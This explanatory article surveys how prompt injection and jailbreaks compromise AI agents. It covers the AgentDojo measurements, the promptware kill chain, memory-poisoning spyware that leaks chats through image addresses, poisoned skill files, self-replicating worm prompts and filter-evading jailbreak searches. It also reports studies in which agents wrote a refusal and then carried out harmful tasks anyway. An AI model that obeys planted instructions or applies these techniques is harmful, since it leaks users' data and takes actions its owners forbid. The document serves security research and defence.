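# How Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection Combine to Make Whole AI Agent Systems Fail

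## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the missing boundary between instructions and data

An AI agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that executes the actions the model proposes, such as sending an email or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its safety training or filters should prevent. Prompt injection means placing text where the model will read it, so that the model follows the text as an instruction against the will of the developer or the user. Either attack makes a chatbot produce bad text, but it can also make an agent take an action with the permissions its owner gave it. A system-level failure occurs when an agent uses those permissions for an action or a disclosure that its owner forbids.

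Security researchers disagree about how to defend against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some want to train the model to resist, some want to enforce a boundary in the software around it, and others assume that attackers will occasionally succeed and try to limit what a compromised agent can do. They disagree because language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text, and nothing inside the model reliably separates the two.

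### How an agent reads and acts

Suppose a software company builds an email assistant on a model from an AI laboratory and writes standing instructions for it, called the system prompt. The company also gives the assistant tools, which are functions for searching the inbox, reading a message, looking up a contact and sending mail. A user asks the assistant to summarise the new messages and answer anything urgent.

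The program puts the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request together into the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. The model then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the program to take some action, here a search of the inbox. The program runs the search and appends the messages it finds to the context. The model reads the longer context and proposes another tool call, perhaps a reply to one of the messages, and the program sends the reply and appends the confirmation. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this repeated cycle of reasoning, acting and observing as the usual design, under the name ReAct.

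The model only writes text, and the program uses that text to act on the mailbox, so anyone who can influence what the model writes can influence what the program does to the mailbox.

### Three attacks on the assistant

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) classify the attacks by who carries them out and whose restrictions they bypass.

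In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around a restriction set by the model's creator. Suppose the creator trained the model to refuse to write fraudulent letters. A user who wants five hundred letters that appear to come from each recipient's bank rewords the request until the assistant writes and sends them.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it overrides the app developer's rules. The company's standing instructions allow the assistant to email only colleagues. The user types something that makes the model disregard this restriction, and the assistant emails a document to a private address. This violates the company's instructions, although the laboratory has no objection to such emails.

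In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of a stranger's email that tells the assistant to forward interesting recent messages to an outside address and then delete the evidence. When the user asks for a morning summary, the program fetches this email along with the rest, and the model treats a sentence in it as an order. The stranger needs the user's email address but no access to the assistant.

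Usage in the field is looser than this. Willison (2024) complained that people often write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of AI attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction matters to buyers of security products because a filter that catches requests for help with fraud may not stop a polite instruction to forward some mail. Anwar and colleagues' scheme treats the user as the attacker in a jailbreak, which is usually right, but a stranger's email can also carry a jailbreak, and then the two weaknesses compound.

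Jailbreaks and prompt injection have different causes. A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, meaning its trained refusals and the filters that check its inputs and outputs. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why the refusals fail. The first is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can make these objectives conflict. One of their attacks asked the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, which made a refusal an unlikely continuation. The effect disappeared when they replaced the opening with a plain greeting. The second reason is that a model learns many skills from its general training, such as reading text in an unusual encoding, that its narrower safety training may not cover, so a request in such a form can get past the refusals. Attacks based on these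 two principles succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests the researchers tried against the GPT-4 and Claude models of early 2023. Those rates are now out of date, but the explanation doesn't depend on them.

A model that falls for an injection may have no gap in its safety training. Forwarding email is harmless in itself, and its developers trained it to follow instructions. The error is that it followed instructions from the wrong person.

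### One stream of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works in, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. For the $t$-th token $y_t$ of its output, that probability is

$$P(y_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the context. Some of them came from the developer, some from the user and some from the stranger's email. The formula has no separate place for any of the three.

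Hofer and colleagues explain that a chat template turns the whole conversation into one sequence, with special tokens marking where the system prompt, the user's words or a tool's result begins. But these markers are tokens like the rest, and the text between them all passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network through which earlier tokens affect later ones. Developers can train a model to give less authority to text after a "tool" marker, but this produces only a strong tendency, whereas a database enforces a rule.

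Anwar and colleagues call this a lack of robust privilege levels. In operating systems, privilege levels let the processor block certain commands from ordinary programs, regardless of how the programs issue them. In a model's context, any token, whatever its source, can in principle influence every token of the output, though this does not establish how often an attacker can exploit that influence.

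Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an optimisation. Let $x_{\text{fixed}}$ be everything in the context that he cannot change: the system prompt, the user's request, the tool descriptions. Let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the text he plants, and $C$ the function that embeds it in, say, the body of an email. He looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

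where $y^{*}$ is the output he wants, such as an announcement that the assistant will now forward the mail. Put a forbidden answer in place of $y^{*}$, let the attacker be the user, and the expression describes a jailbreak. The researchers could therefore take two automated jailbreak methods and adapt them to agents. GCG uses the model's own gradients to pick better tokens for the attack text step by step. TAP has a second model write candidate texts and revise them in light of how the target responds. The fixed part of the context even helps the attacker, because it already contains the names and formats of the tools, and his text need not explain how to send an email.

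### Telephones, databases and memory

Telephone engineers faced the same problem of mixing instructions with data, and solved it. In the 1960s, AT&T's network carried its control signals as tones on the same line as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a phone hacker named John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complex and tried to keep them secret, but according to Schneier, none of these measures could stop the whole class of attacks. In the 1980s, Signaling System 7 fixed the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, where callers' tones could not affect them.

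Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input directly into a string, a visitor can enter a "username" with punctuation that ends the command early, then add a command of their own, such as one that deletes a table. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task because the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) pointed out that developers were building GPT-3 products by joining strings in the same way. It proposed the name "prompt injection", though the phrase had appeared on Twitter that May. The fix for SQL injection is the prepared statement, or parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so the database never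 interprets the value as a command.

Computer memory has a similar history. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a program set aside room for, and the excess can end up running as code. One fix is non-executable memory, where the operating system marks a region as data and the processor will not run anything stored there.

All three repairs establish control-data separation, a boundary that keeps data from being executed as commands. Willison first hoped for the same separation in language models, through an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for "instruction" and "input", and that injections in the input field still worked. Four days after naming the problem, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had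 no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the two-slot solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the model architecture of the time.

Part of the difficulty is that a model uses the same process to read text and to follow instructions. A database can store a username without interpreting it, and prepared statements rely on this. To summarise an email, however, a model has to interpret its sentences, including any commands, and that interpretation influences the next token. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

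The other part would remain even if someone redesigned the model, because agents have to follow some of the instructions they find. A user might ask an agent to pay a bill in a file that contains the amount, the account number and perhaps a request to quote a reference number. Or a user might ask it to do whatever a colleague wants in her last message. Both tasks would be impossible under a rule that fetched text may never affect an action. Whether the agent should follow a request from the colleague or from a stranger depends on what the user would want, and no marker in the text records that. Schneier makes a related point when he says that data affecting the code is a feature of these models.

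David C thinks prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection largely has been. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Schneier expects that a researcher will one day separate the paths for instructions and data, and Anwar and colleagues list this separation as an open research question. None of them offers a proof. Their arguments give good reason to say that current models have no guarantee against prompt injection, though a model without one could still fail very rarely.

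### From demonstrations to measurements

In Goodside's examples the attacker typed directly into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone else writes the text, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection for them. They built a mock assistant with tools for search, email, contacts and memory, and also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in comments in a page's source code, where a visitor would not see them. In one test the hidden instructions were to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion, with no method specified. The chatbot talked about the weather, moved on to the user's job, and came back to the question when it got no answer. In the mock assistant, an email containing an injection made the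 model read the address book and send the same injection to the user's contacts.

Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but it did not block the same kind of text from a web page. Attacks on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked less well and lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These tests show that the attacks were possible in early 2023, but the mock tools returned prepared content, and the researchers did not try to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

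For that, the field mostly uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 working tools between them. Each test pairs a user task, which is an honest request such as counting today's appointments, with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants, such as being sent a security code from the inbox. The attack text fills a placeholder where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and which the agent will come across during the user's task. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gave 629 cases: 40×6 for the workspace, 21×5 for Slack, 20×7 for travel and 16×9 for the bank.

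After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated world. Did the appointments come out right? Did an email with the code leave the outbox? The designers avoided a language model as judge because an injection good enough to capture the agent might capture the judge as well. Three scores come out:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it solves the user's task, without harmful side effects, although the injection is there.
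- Targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker gets what he wanted.

The attack score has to be read alongside the usefulness scores, because an agent that refuses every request would have a perfect record against attackers. An agent can also appear secure because it is incompetent. Among 2024 models, Debenedetti and colleagues found the more capable ones easier to attack, and suspected that weak models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. This pattern has not held in general. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP on 80 task pairs, it succeeded in 45.2% of attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in roughly 5% on GPT-5.

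A success rate also depends on the attack used. On Qwen3-4B, GCG reached only 24.1%. In the 2024 tests, a standard injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases, and about half as often when it addressed the model by a competitor's name. The rate also varies with the mix of tasks. It was 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers write much of what the agent reads, and zero for a travel task that required two unrelated malicious actions in a row. The designers therefore meant AgentDojo to accept new attacks, especially adaptive ones, which are designed or revised against the particular defence under test. It has grown to over 900 pairs, partly because *agentdojo inspect*, an extension in the US government's data catalogue, added tasks on mass data theft. It remains in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on its four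 original settings.

A 2024 study found that injections rarely worked when the attacker's goal was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code. If this was because the models had been trained to be cautious, an attacker with such a goal must get the model to treat his text as an instruction and also overcome that caution, as a jailbreak does.

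## How an injected instruction and a jailbreak combine in one agent

To get a harmful action out of someone else's agent, an attacker who plants text needs three things to go his way:

1. The model takes the planted text as a command.
2. The model's safeguards do not stop the action, either because the text gets past them or because they have no objection to what it asks.
3. The surrounding system permits the action. The agent has a tool for it, and no rule in the program blocks it.

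Suppose a stranger writes an email instructing the user's email assistant to forward him the login code that the user's bank has just sent. The stranger gets the code only if the model treats the email as an order rather than as text to summarise, the model ignores its training to be cautious with login codes, and the program lets the assistant write to an address the user has never written to before.

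Ordinary software handles permissions, so we can assume for now that the system permits everything the agent has tools for. That leaves four cases, depending on whether the model keeps instructions and data apart and whether its safeguards work.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Separation holds** | Planted text has no authority. The agent serves its user and refuses the user's harmful requests. | Planted text has no authority, but a user who jailbreaks the agent can make it do harm. |
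| **Separation fails** | A stranger can order any action the safeguards have no objection to, such as forwarding a file. | A stranger can order anything the agent's permissions allow. |

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used a jailbreak but no injection. The operators used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into other organisations' systems. They got past its refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Because the instructions came from the agent's own users, even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not have hindered the attack. Tighter permissions would not have helped much either, since the attackers set them. The remaining defences were the model's safeguards and any monitoring Anthropic did of its accounts.

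An injection with no jailbreak is more awkward for people who build agents, because nothing in it need look wrong.

### Harmful actions that look ordinary

A model can learn to recognise a request for help with fraud from its content, because such a request is harmful whoever makes it. But forwarding a file is harmful only if the wrong person asked for it or receives it, and the model may not be able to tell that from the request.

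*Mind the Web* (2025) describes an attack on agents that operate a web browser. When a user asked for a summary, a comment planted on the page led the agent to send a local file to the attacker's server. In this method, which the paper calls task-aligned injection, the planted text is written to look like a legitimate part of the task material, so following it looks like doing the task well. The method was highly effective against agents with open-ended tasks, where the model plans its own steps, and it bypassed the models' built-in safety mechanisms.

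Filters that check an agent's output can also miss harm that is spread across a sequence of actions. Anwar and colleagues note that outputs that each seem innocuous may add up to something a filter was supposed to block. For example, reading a file, opening a web form and pasting text into the form are each routine for a browser agent, but together they can leak the file's contents.

An attacker can often choose a goal that doesn't require an openly harmful instruction. Injections that asked for a security code mostly failed in the 2024 tests, but an assistant told to forward all of the morning's mail also gives away any security code in it, even if the instruction never mentions one. Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks doesn't help against such an instruction, because nothing in it triggers the safeguards.

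Other goals are harder to disguise. If an attacker wants an assistant to write every contact a convincing plea for money, or a coding agent to build a back door into a program, the model has probably been trained to refuse the request itself. The injected text then has to include a jailbreak as well as the instruction.

### Entry and escalation

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, place injection and jailbreaking at the start of a longer sequence. Security analysts use "kill chain" for a breakdown of an attack into stages, which lets defenders look for a way to interrupt it at each one. The paper uses the word "promptware" for text, images or audio that work like malware once a model reads them, and gives promptware seven stages:

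1. In initial access, the attacker gets his text into the model's context. This is prompt injection.
2. In privilege escalation, the text overcomes a constraint on what the model will do. This is jailbreaking.
3. In reconnaissance, the text has the model look for files, tools and data within its reach.
4. In persistence, the text gets itself stored where later sessions will read it again.
5. In command and control, the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
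6. In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective are the theft, fraud or sabotage that the attacker was after.

Attackers can skip stages. For example, an attacker who already knows the target application doesn't need reconnaissance. But command and control depends on persistence.

Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" to mean a model's willingness to do what it is able to do, whereas "privilege escalation" usually means gaining the rights of a more powerful account on a computer. They write that the model "can perform certain tasks but will not", and that a jailbreak removes the "will not". A jailbreak therefore gives the agent no new tools. The email assistant was always able to send five hundred fraudulent letters, and only its refusals prevented it. The possible harm depends on the permissions the agent already had.

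One of the paper's cases, a March 2024 demonstration called Morris II, exploited both weaknesses with a single message. An ordinary email brought a role-playing jailbreak into an email assistant's context, and the assistant then leaked data, sent spam, and copied the attack into its outgoing mail.

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each went through. In their table, 13 cases have four stages and nine have five, for a total of 22 with four or more. No case has more than five. They give this total as at least 21 in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction, and the lower figure matches the table's count for 2025 and January 2026 alone. Attacks with four or more stages became more common, from none of three cases in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that.

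These counts show that four- and five-stage attacks are possible against widely used products. They provide little evidence of how common such attacks are, because they come from cases chosen for their prominence, many of which are demonstrations by security researchers. Part of the growth must also come from changes in the products, because an attacker cannot store anything in an assistant that has no memory.

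The survey also doesn't show how often an injection needs a jailbreak, because it defines privilege escalation broadly. The category covers getting past a developer's instructions as well as trained refusals, and some entries describe getting past a request for the user's approval. Initial access ends as soon as the text reaches the context, whether or not the model obeys it. Of the 36 cases, 33 have an entry for privilege escalation. The exceptions are text hidden in an image, text hidden on a page that ChatGPT's search function read, and text placed after the hash sign in a web address. Ten of the 33 entries read "instruction override", which seems to mean that the model obeyed the wrong text, and another 12 read "control bypass". Only two mention a role-playing jailbreak, and a third describes a jailbreak that uses harmful requests drawn in ASCII art.

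In November 2024, someone used tricks such as posing as an administrator to get $47,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by Freysa, an AI agent. Brodt and colleagues count this as escalation, but safety training doesn't generally forbid sending money. On the narrower definition, where a jailbreak defeats trained refusals or filters, many of the 33 cases may not have needed one. Brodt and colleagues themselves accept that initial access alone may be enough if the injected instruction is something the model would do anyway.

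### Why the two weaknesses are linked

Developers could defend against injection by fine-tuning models to detect hijacking attempts, where hijacking is Anwar and colleagues' word for making a model produce an output of the attacker's choosing. They write that this "may only add limited robustness against hijacking", because models already fine-tuned to detect malicious requests remain vulnerable to jailbreaks.

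The reasoning is that training a model to ignore planted commands gives it a tendency to ignore them, just as training it to refuse gives it a tendency to refuse. Jailbreaks show that the right input can overcome such a tendency. An attacker could then write one text that both gives the order and weakens the model's tendency to ignore it. Resistance to injection and resistance to jailbreaks would not be independent defenses, because the same technique might defeat both.

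Anwar and colleagues did not test this conjecture, and there are reasons to think it overstates the problem. A user trying to jailbreak a model sees every refusal and can try again within seconds, while an attacker who emails an injection may have it read only once, among other text, and get no response to learn from. Automated injections also worked far less often against GPT-5 than against a small open model, so resistance can improve substantially, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training. Still, the conjecture is a good reason not to treat the success rates of injections and jailbreaks as unrelated.

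### Refusals weaken inside an agent

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, concludes that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. Two of the experiments it cites compared the same models as chatbots and as browser agents.

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent, such as sending a blackmail message or guessing the password to someone's account. Each task had a chat version. For example, the chat version of one task asked for the text of a blackmail letter, and the browser version also gave an address to send it to. The researchers built imitation websites for most of the tasks so that nothing reached the public. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot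 but attempted 74% as a browser agent. After the researchers reworded the requests that the agent had refused, the agent's total rose to 98%.

The gap varied widely between models. With no rewording, the agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the tasks, the one on Gemini 1.5 attempted 25%, and those on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. Putting a model in an agent therefore does not necessarily make it refuse less. But with rewording, even the Claude and Llama agents attempted 40% and 73%. All the figures count attempts, whether or not the agent finished the task, and a model judged them, with some errors in both directions.

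Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations. To see whether a long context was enough to weaken refusals, they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, and found an effect only for Gemini. They also gave the chatbots dummy tools for sending email and posting messages, which made little difference. They hypothesize that developers had not done safety training in settings that combine long contexts with tools. This would be an instance of the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described for jailbreaks, where a model's skills extend further than its safety training. If so, an attacker would not have to look for the gap, because agents normally work in those settings.

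Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, turned a chatbot into an agent one part at a time. They made ten harmful requests three times each to GPT-4o, which as a plain chatbot refused all 30. Their agent program, OpenHands, copies the user's goal into the system prompt, and that change alone lowered clear refusals to 93.3%. Clear refusals fell to 73.3% when the model also had to produce its actions step by step, and to 53.3% when it could see the web pages and the record of its earlier actions. The complete agent carried out the harmful task in 33.3% of runs. Refusals fell less when the model planned all its actions at the outset than when it chose them one at a time, perhaps because the purpose is easier to see in a whole plan than in a single click.

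In some runs the agent wrote a refusal and then carried on with the task. Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing when one of their agents declined twice to look up how to smuggle cash and then clicked the search button. In a chat window a refusal ends the exchange, but an agent program keeps prompting the model for the next action, and each step is another chance for the model to comply.

With 30 runs per setting, the fall from 100% to 93.3% amounts to two runs, so the sizes of the separate effects are rough. When Chiang and colleagues replaced their imitation sites with real ones, clear refusals dropped by another 43.3 percentage points, to 10%, but the agent completed only 3.3% of the tasks because it couldn't handle the more complicated pages. That protection would disappear if agents became better at using such pages.

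In both studies the harmful request came from the user. A planted request arrives in the result of a tool call, which has less authority, so the effect of copying the goal into the system prompt probably does not apply to it. The effects of long records and step-by-step action might apply, although in Chiang and colleagues' tests step-by-step action weakened refusals only once the goal was in the system prompt. The models also date from 2024, and developers have since had time to train on agent tasks. Still, the two papers establish that an agent's refusal rate can't be inferred from chat tests, so a developer who relies on refusals to stop injected requests has to measure them in the finished agent.

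### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it leaves the model unable to do the task. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax. It can be large when the jailbreak relies on a cipher, because the model has to decode the request and encode its answer while doing the task.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues), which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports how this tax changes as models improve. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to five Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. These losses are relative,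 so a model that normally answers 60% of the questions correctly would get about 40% after losing a third.

Much of the difference came from ciphers that only the stronger models could decode. Jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play, reduced the performance of every model above Haiku by less than 10%. This matters for injections because an attacker who plants text in an email can use role-play as easily as anyone else.

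The most successful method was an automated one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which keeps revising a piece of text in front of the question until the filter lets the question through. On a set of 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced those models' performance by less than 5%. The search requires sending many queries and seeing whether the filter blocked each one, which an attacker who only sends emails can't do. But that attacker could in principle open an account with the same product, find a text that works there, and plant it elsewhere.

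The multiple-choice results may not hold for an agent that operates a mailbox. In the one preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors may build up over many steps of reasoning, though they did not test this. A jailbreak might therefore still interfere with a long, complicated attack, but forwarding a file takes only one or two tool calls, which leaves much less room for errors to build up.

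### Three hundred attempts

An attack that rarely succeeds can still become likely to succeed over many attempts. Let $p$ be the chance that the model treats planted text as a command, $q$ the chance that such a command gets past the safeguards, and $r$ the chance that the system then permits the action. One attempt succeeds with probability $pqr$.

Take some invented numbers. The model obeys 5% of planted texts, 20% of those get past its safeguards, and the system permits everything, so that $r = 1$. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, which may sound tolerable. But sending email costs almost nothing, and a stranger could write to 300 users of the assistant once each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

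$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

If the developer halves both rates, a single attempt succeeds with probability $0.025 \times 0.10 = 0.0025$, a quarter of what it was, but the chance of at least one success over 300 attempts is still about 53%. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate of a single attempt to about 0.017%, or one in 5,850. If the action looks ordinary, the safeguards don't stop it, so $q$ becomes 1. At the original injection rate, each attempt then succeeds 5% of the time, and the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success after 59 emails.

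Real attempts are not independent, which can make an attacker's chance of success far lower than the 95% for independent attempts. Suppose one text in a hundred works every time and the other 99 never work. An attacker who picks a text at random and sends it 300 times has a 1% chance of success, because either every attempt works or none does. More generally, let $\theta$ be the success rate of a text, which varies from text to text with an average of 1%. The chance of at least one success in 300 tries with the same text is $1 - E[(1-\theta)^{300}]$, where $E$ is the average over texts. Since $(1-\theta)^{300}$ is convex in $\theta$, this chance cannot exceed the chance for independent attempts.

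An attacker who knows this will vary his texts, and if he can see which come close, he will improve them, so later attempts may succeed more often than early ones. Defenders can also adapt by blocking a sender or updating a filter after the first attack they notice. The formula shows why a low success rate on one attempt is weak reassurance, but only experiments with repeated attacks can show what happens in a particular system.

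Multiplying $p$ by $q$ can mislead in a similar way. The 20% in the example is the pass rate among texts that the model has already taken as commands. A developer is more likely to have measured separately how often injections work and how often jailbreaks do. If 5% of texts succeed as injections and 20% of the same texts would succeed as jailbreaks, anywhere from zero to 5% could do both. The share would be close to 5% if the same qualities make a text good at both, as Anwar and colleagues' conjecture suggests.

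Forbidding the action makes the product zero, which better training does not do. Suppose the program refuses to send mail to anyone outside the user's contacts, and the model cannot change the rule or the contact list. Then $r = 0$ for the stranger's order, and the product stays zero no matter how many attempts the stranger makes, whether the attempts are independent, or how well the jailbreak works. But this applies only to that action. If the assistant can also put text into a calendar entry that outsiders can read, the stranger can ask it to put the login code there, and the calculation starts again with $r = 1$.

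## How one injected text spreads through memory, tools and other agents

An injected text does more damage if the agent stores it where it will later be loaded into another context. Suppose the email assistant keeps notes about its user, and a stranger's email gets it to save a note that invoices now go to a new address. A week later, the program loads the note into the context next to the user's real preferences. The email is no longer in the context, and nothing in the note shows that it came from a stranger.

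Agent systems constantly pass text from one component to the next. A search result becomes a summary, the summary becomes a saved note or a message, and another agent takes the message as its task. Usually no step marks the text as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, contrasts agents with web browsers, which mostly load scripts from explicit addresses and so have a record of where each one came from. Agents rarely have such a record for an instruction. Labelling the inputs would only partly help, because a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document can't be cleanly separated into trusted and untrusted parts.

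### Memory: the SpAIware attack

In 2024 ChatGPT gained a memory feature. The model could call a tool to save something about the user, and the program added the saved memories to every new conversation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on a security research blog, describes how a web page could turn this feature into spyware in the ChatGPT app for Mac:

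1. The user had ChatGPT read an untrusted page or document.
2. Instructions in that page made the model save a new memory, which was itself an instruction.
3. The program loaded this memory into every later conversation.
4. The memory made the model add an image to its replies, with the conversation's text in the image's web address. When the app fetched the image, it sent that text to the attacker's server. The image could be invisible.

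A single successful injection sent the attacker all of the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, in that conversation and later ones. Saving a memory is an ordinary action, so the model's safeguards were unlikely to block it.

OpenAI had known about the image trick since April 2023. In December 2023 it introduced a check on addresses, but only the web version enforced it, and the Mac app shipped without it. When the researcher reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He sent a working demonstration of the full attack in June, and OpenAI blocked the image route in the app in September. A web page could still write to memory after the fix, so an attacker who found another way to send out the stolen text could have used planted memories again.

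Brodt and colleagues call this persistence in their seven-stage model. They distinguish this kind of memory from stored documents that return only when a search finds them relevant. An archived email has no effect until the user asks about something similar, so the attacker has to guess what the user will ask. A ChatGPT memory returned every time, whatever the user asked. In October 2024, another demonstration used a planted memory to make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a GitHub page, so the attacker could change them after the injection.

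### Files: poisoned skills

A skill file is a text file, usually in Markdown, that tells an agent how to do a type of task. People download skill files from public collections and copy them between projects, often with little review, and the agent program loads them as part of its instructions. An attacker who publishes a skill file therefore doesn't have to make the model mistake data for instructions, because the program already presents the file as instructions.

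Manjusha and Emani (2026), in *Poisoned Skills*, tested whether such a file could also carry a jailbreak. They built a question-answering agent that constructed its system prompt from a Markdown file. The jailbreak they planted in that file combined conflicting role-play personas with text from an automated attack tool. They asked seven open-weight models 270 questions that the models should refuse, 30 in each of nine categories such as malware and physical harm. With a harmless file, the models gave substantive help on an average of 0.5% of the questions. With the poisoned file, the average rose to 44.8%. Gemma 4 gave such help most often, on 68.9% of the questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash least often, on 13.7%.

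The researchers also tried disguising the text. Replacing the spaces in each question with invisible characters left the average almost unchanged at 43.4%, and a phonetic spelling reduced it to 30.1%. The plain version is the realistic one, because both disguises changed the user's question and an attacker who controls only the file could not do that.

Manjusha and Emani's experiment shows that a jailbreak works from a skill file. It doesn't show that the file makes the jailbreak work better, because they did not try the same jailbreak in a user's message. Their agent had no tools and answered each question once. An automated classifier judged the answers, and the researchers have not yet checked its labels against human labels. They use "propagates" to mean that a jailbreak passes from the file into the agent, and they did not test whether it passes from one agent to another.

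In their setup, the user asks the forbidden question, but an attacker would have little reason to wait for that. A more worrying possibility, which they did not test, is that a skill file weakens an agent's refusals, so that an email a month later can give it a harmful order without including a jailbreak.

An agent that can edit its own instruction files can be tricked into adding an attacker's text to them. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AgentWorm* using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging services. OpenClaw keeps its working rules in a Markdown file and loads that file into the system prompt at the start of every session, without checking who wrote it. The researchers got agents to add an attacker's text to the file, then restarted each agent five times. The text was still there in all 90 trials.

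### Messages: text that copies itself

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the email attack Morris II on the same principle. If $G$ is the model and $\Vert$ joins pieces of text, their self-replicating prompt $x$ has the property

$$G(w \,\Vert\, x \,\Vert\, y) \rightarrow \text{payload} \,\Vert\, x,$$

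where $w$ and $y$ are whatever surrounds it in the context. The model's output contains the harmful content and also another copy of $x$. Cohen and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, with the difference that an ordinary prompt makes a model produce data, while this one makes it produce another prompt.

In one version, the email assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, searching the user's stored mail for relevant messages and adding them to the context before drafting a reply. A poisoned email stayed in the store until a new message caused the search to return it. The model then copied its text and some of the user's private information into the reply, which the recipient's assistant also stored. In the other version, an instruction in an image made the program forward the email immediately.

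*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) extended the idea from email to agents that talk to each other directly. The injected text spread through simulated groups of 10 to 50 agents, but it stopped spreading when the agents' memory ranked it too low to retrieve it into the context. Agent Smith, another 2024 attack, used an image that agents passed to each other in conversation.

The injected text does not have to copy itself if the agents divide the work. Typically, one agent reads web pages, another runs code, and a coordinating agent assigns tasks. Triedman and colleagues showed in 2025 that a malicious page could hijack such a system through the reading agent's report. The coordinator treats the report as trusted output from another agent and passes the attacker's code to the agent that runs code. The reading agent may have followed its instructions throughout, since it was asked to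 report what it found.

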